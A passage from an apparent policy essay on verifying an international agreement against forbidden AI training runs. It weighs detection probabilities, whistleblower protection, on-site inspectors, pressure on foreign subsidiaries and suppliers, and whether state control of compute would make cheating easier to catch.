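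In the last row, the company gains $5 billion from the run and avoids losing $6 billion, so it would not be deterred even if it were certain to be discovered.

The company's own government already knows about the run, so detection by domestic auditors and police no longer matters. The threshold instead applies to the chance that a foreign government finds out, which is likely to be lower. In the earlier example, 200 employees with a 0.2 percent chance each of reporting gave a 33 percent chance of at least one report. If secrecy laws cut each employee's chance to 0.02 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 4 percent.

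A firmer foreign response could still deter the company. If the company were certain to lose the $100 billion of foreign business if caught, the threshold in the last row would be 11 percent. But its government could promise to cover the loss, and then only the government's own calculation would matter.

Suppose the government values the run at $55 billion and foreign sanctions would cost it $100 billion. If it could keep the model and was sure that sanctions would follow discovery, a 55 percent chance of discovery would deter it. If it thought other countries would impose sanctions only half the time, even certain discovery would not deter it. If those countries could also cancel its gain whenever they responded, for example by destroying the model, the chance of discovery needed to deter it would be 35 percent if it was sure they would respond and 71 percent if it thought they would respond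 only half the time.

### Protecting people who report their own government

Researchers disagree about how much insiders would reveal. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programs and staff interviews are likely to be effective, citing strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Biopreparat operated for 14 years before its first major defection, which supports the more cautious view.

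Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports narrow and private. An engineer could tell inspectors that a forbidden run had taken place without publishing the model or its code. This would give the engineer's government less reason to treat the report as espionage, although a government that had ordered the run would probably do so anyway.

Private interviews are hard to arrange, even when inspectors have the right to hold them. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. By late January 2003 the inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and all had insisted that an official be present. The inspectors do not appear to have taken anyone out of the country. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so the scientists may have had little to reveal, but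 even honest people were evidently afraid to be seen talking to inspectors alone.

Routine interviews could reduce that fear. If inspectors chose 40 of a project's 200 staff at random, being interviewed would not mark anyone as an informant. If each person interviewed had a 2 percent chance of revealing a violation, the inspectors would have a 55 percent chance of learning about it. But they would need a complete staff list, and a government could omit the people at a hidden site.

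A whistleblower who escapes abroad may still need protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The asylum proposed in the MIRI draft would therefore have to include physical security, and probably resettlement for the whistleblower's family.

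### Foreign staff, subsidiaries and suppliers

An agreement could also station international inspectors permanently in data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas many technical methods need years of research. A government could expel them, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors in 2002 and 2009. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a country refusing to cooperate was hiding a violation, and an agreement could make the refusal a breach. The North Korean expulsions alerted other governments but did not stop the weapons program.

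Foreign researchers at an AI developer may notice things that inspectors miss, and they have less reason than citizens to keep the country's secrets. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and the NSA's proposed clearances would force those companies to seek exemptions or restrict sensitive work to Americans. The clearances may protect code-breaking methods, but if governments applied the same rule to frontier training, it would exclude some of the people most likely to report a violation.

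Other countries can also punish the parts of a company within their reach. They could fine its local subsidiaries, seize their assets and prosecute suppliers that knowingly helped. But a court may excuse a company whose own government gave it no choice. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and China's government told the court that it had required them to do so. A jury found for the buyers in 2013 and the trial court ordered the defendants to pay about $147 million, but an appeals court threw out the case in 2021 because of the conflict with Chinese law. Countries that wanted to deter state-directed training runs would have to say in their laws that a foreign government's orders are no defence.

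Suppliers might face penalties whether or not they complied with sanctions. Under a 2021 law, Chinese companies can sue businesses that carry out foreign sanctions against them. A chip vendor with customers in both countries could be fined in the United States for supplying a Chinese project and sued in China for cutting it off. It would probably obey whichever country mattered more to its business.

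### Would central control make cheating easier to find?

State control could also make an AI agreement easier to enforce. If a government moved its advanced chips into a few national facilities, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch and only one management to question. Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring to be politically easier when computing power is concentrated, because fewer governments would have to take part.

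The advantage applies mainly to projects that a government declares. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to hide its work, perhaps by spreading a training run over many sites with around 5,000 chips each. A large official project might even help the state hide this work, because it would give the state a reason to buy chips and hire researchers, and the state could then move them elsewhere.

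Governments can also order restraint. According to Reuters, three competing developers suspended valuable research because the NSA asked them to, and no threat of a fine has become public. In 2025 Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, although the companies wanted them. If both governments intended to keep an AI agreement, this kind of influence would probably restrain their companies better than the fines in existing AI laws.

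The cryptography pause is weaker evidence that a government would restrain itself. The NSA wanted to keep code-breaking methods away from rivals, and under its proposal it would see the results first. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the proposal amounted to nationalising the research, and that foreign companies would carry on with it. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. American companies might not accept a much longer pause unless they could see that their Chinese competitors had stopped too.

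China would have had trouble confirming that the Americans had stopped. The pause had lasted weeks before the public heard of it, and published accounts still differ on whether every company complied.
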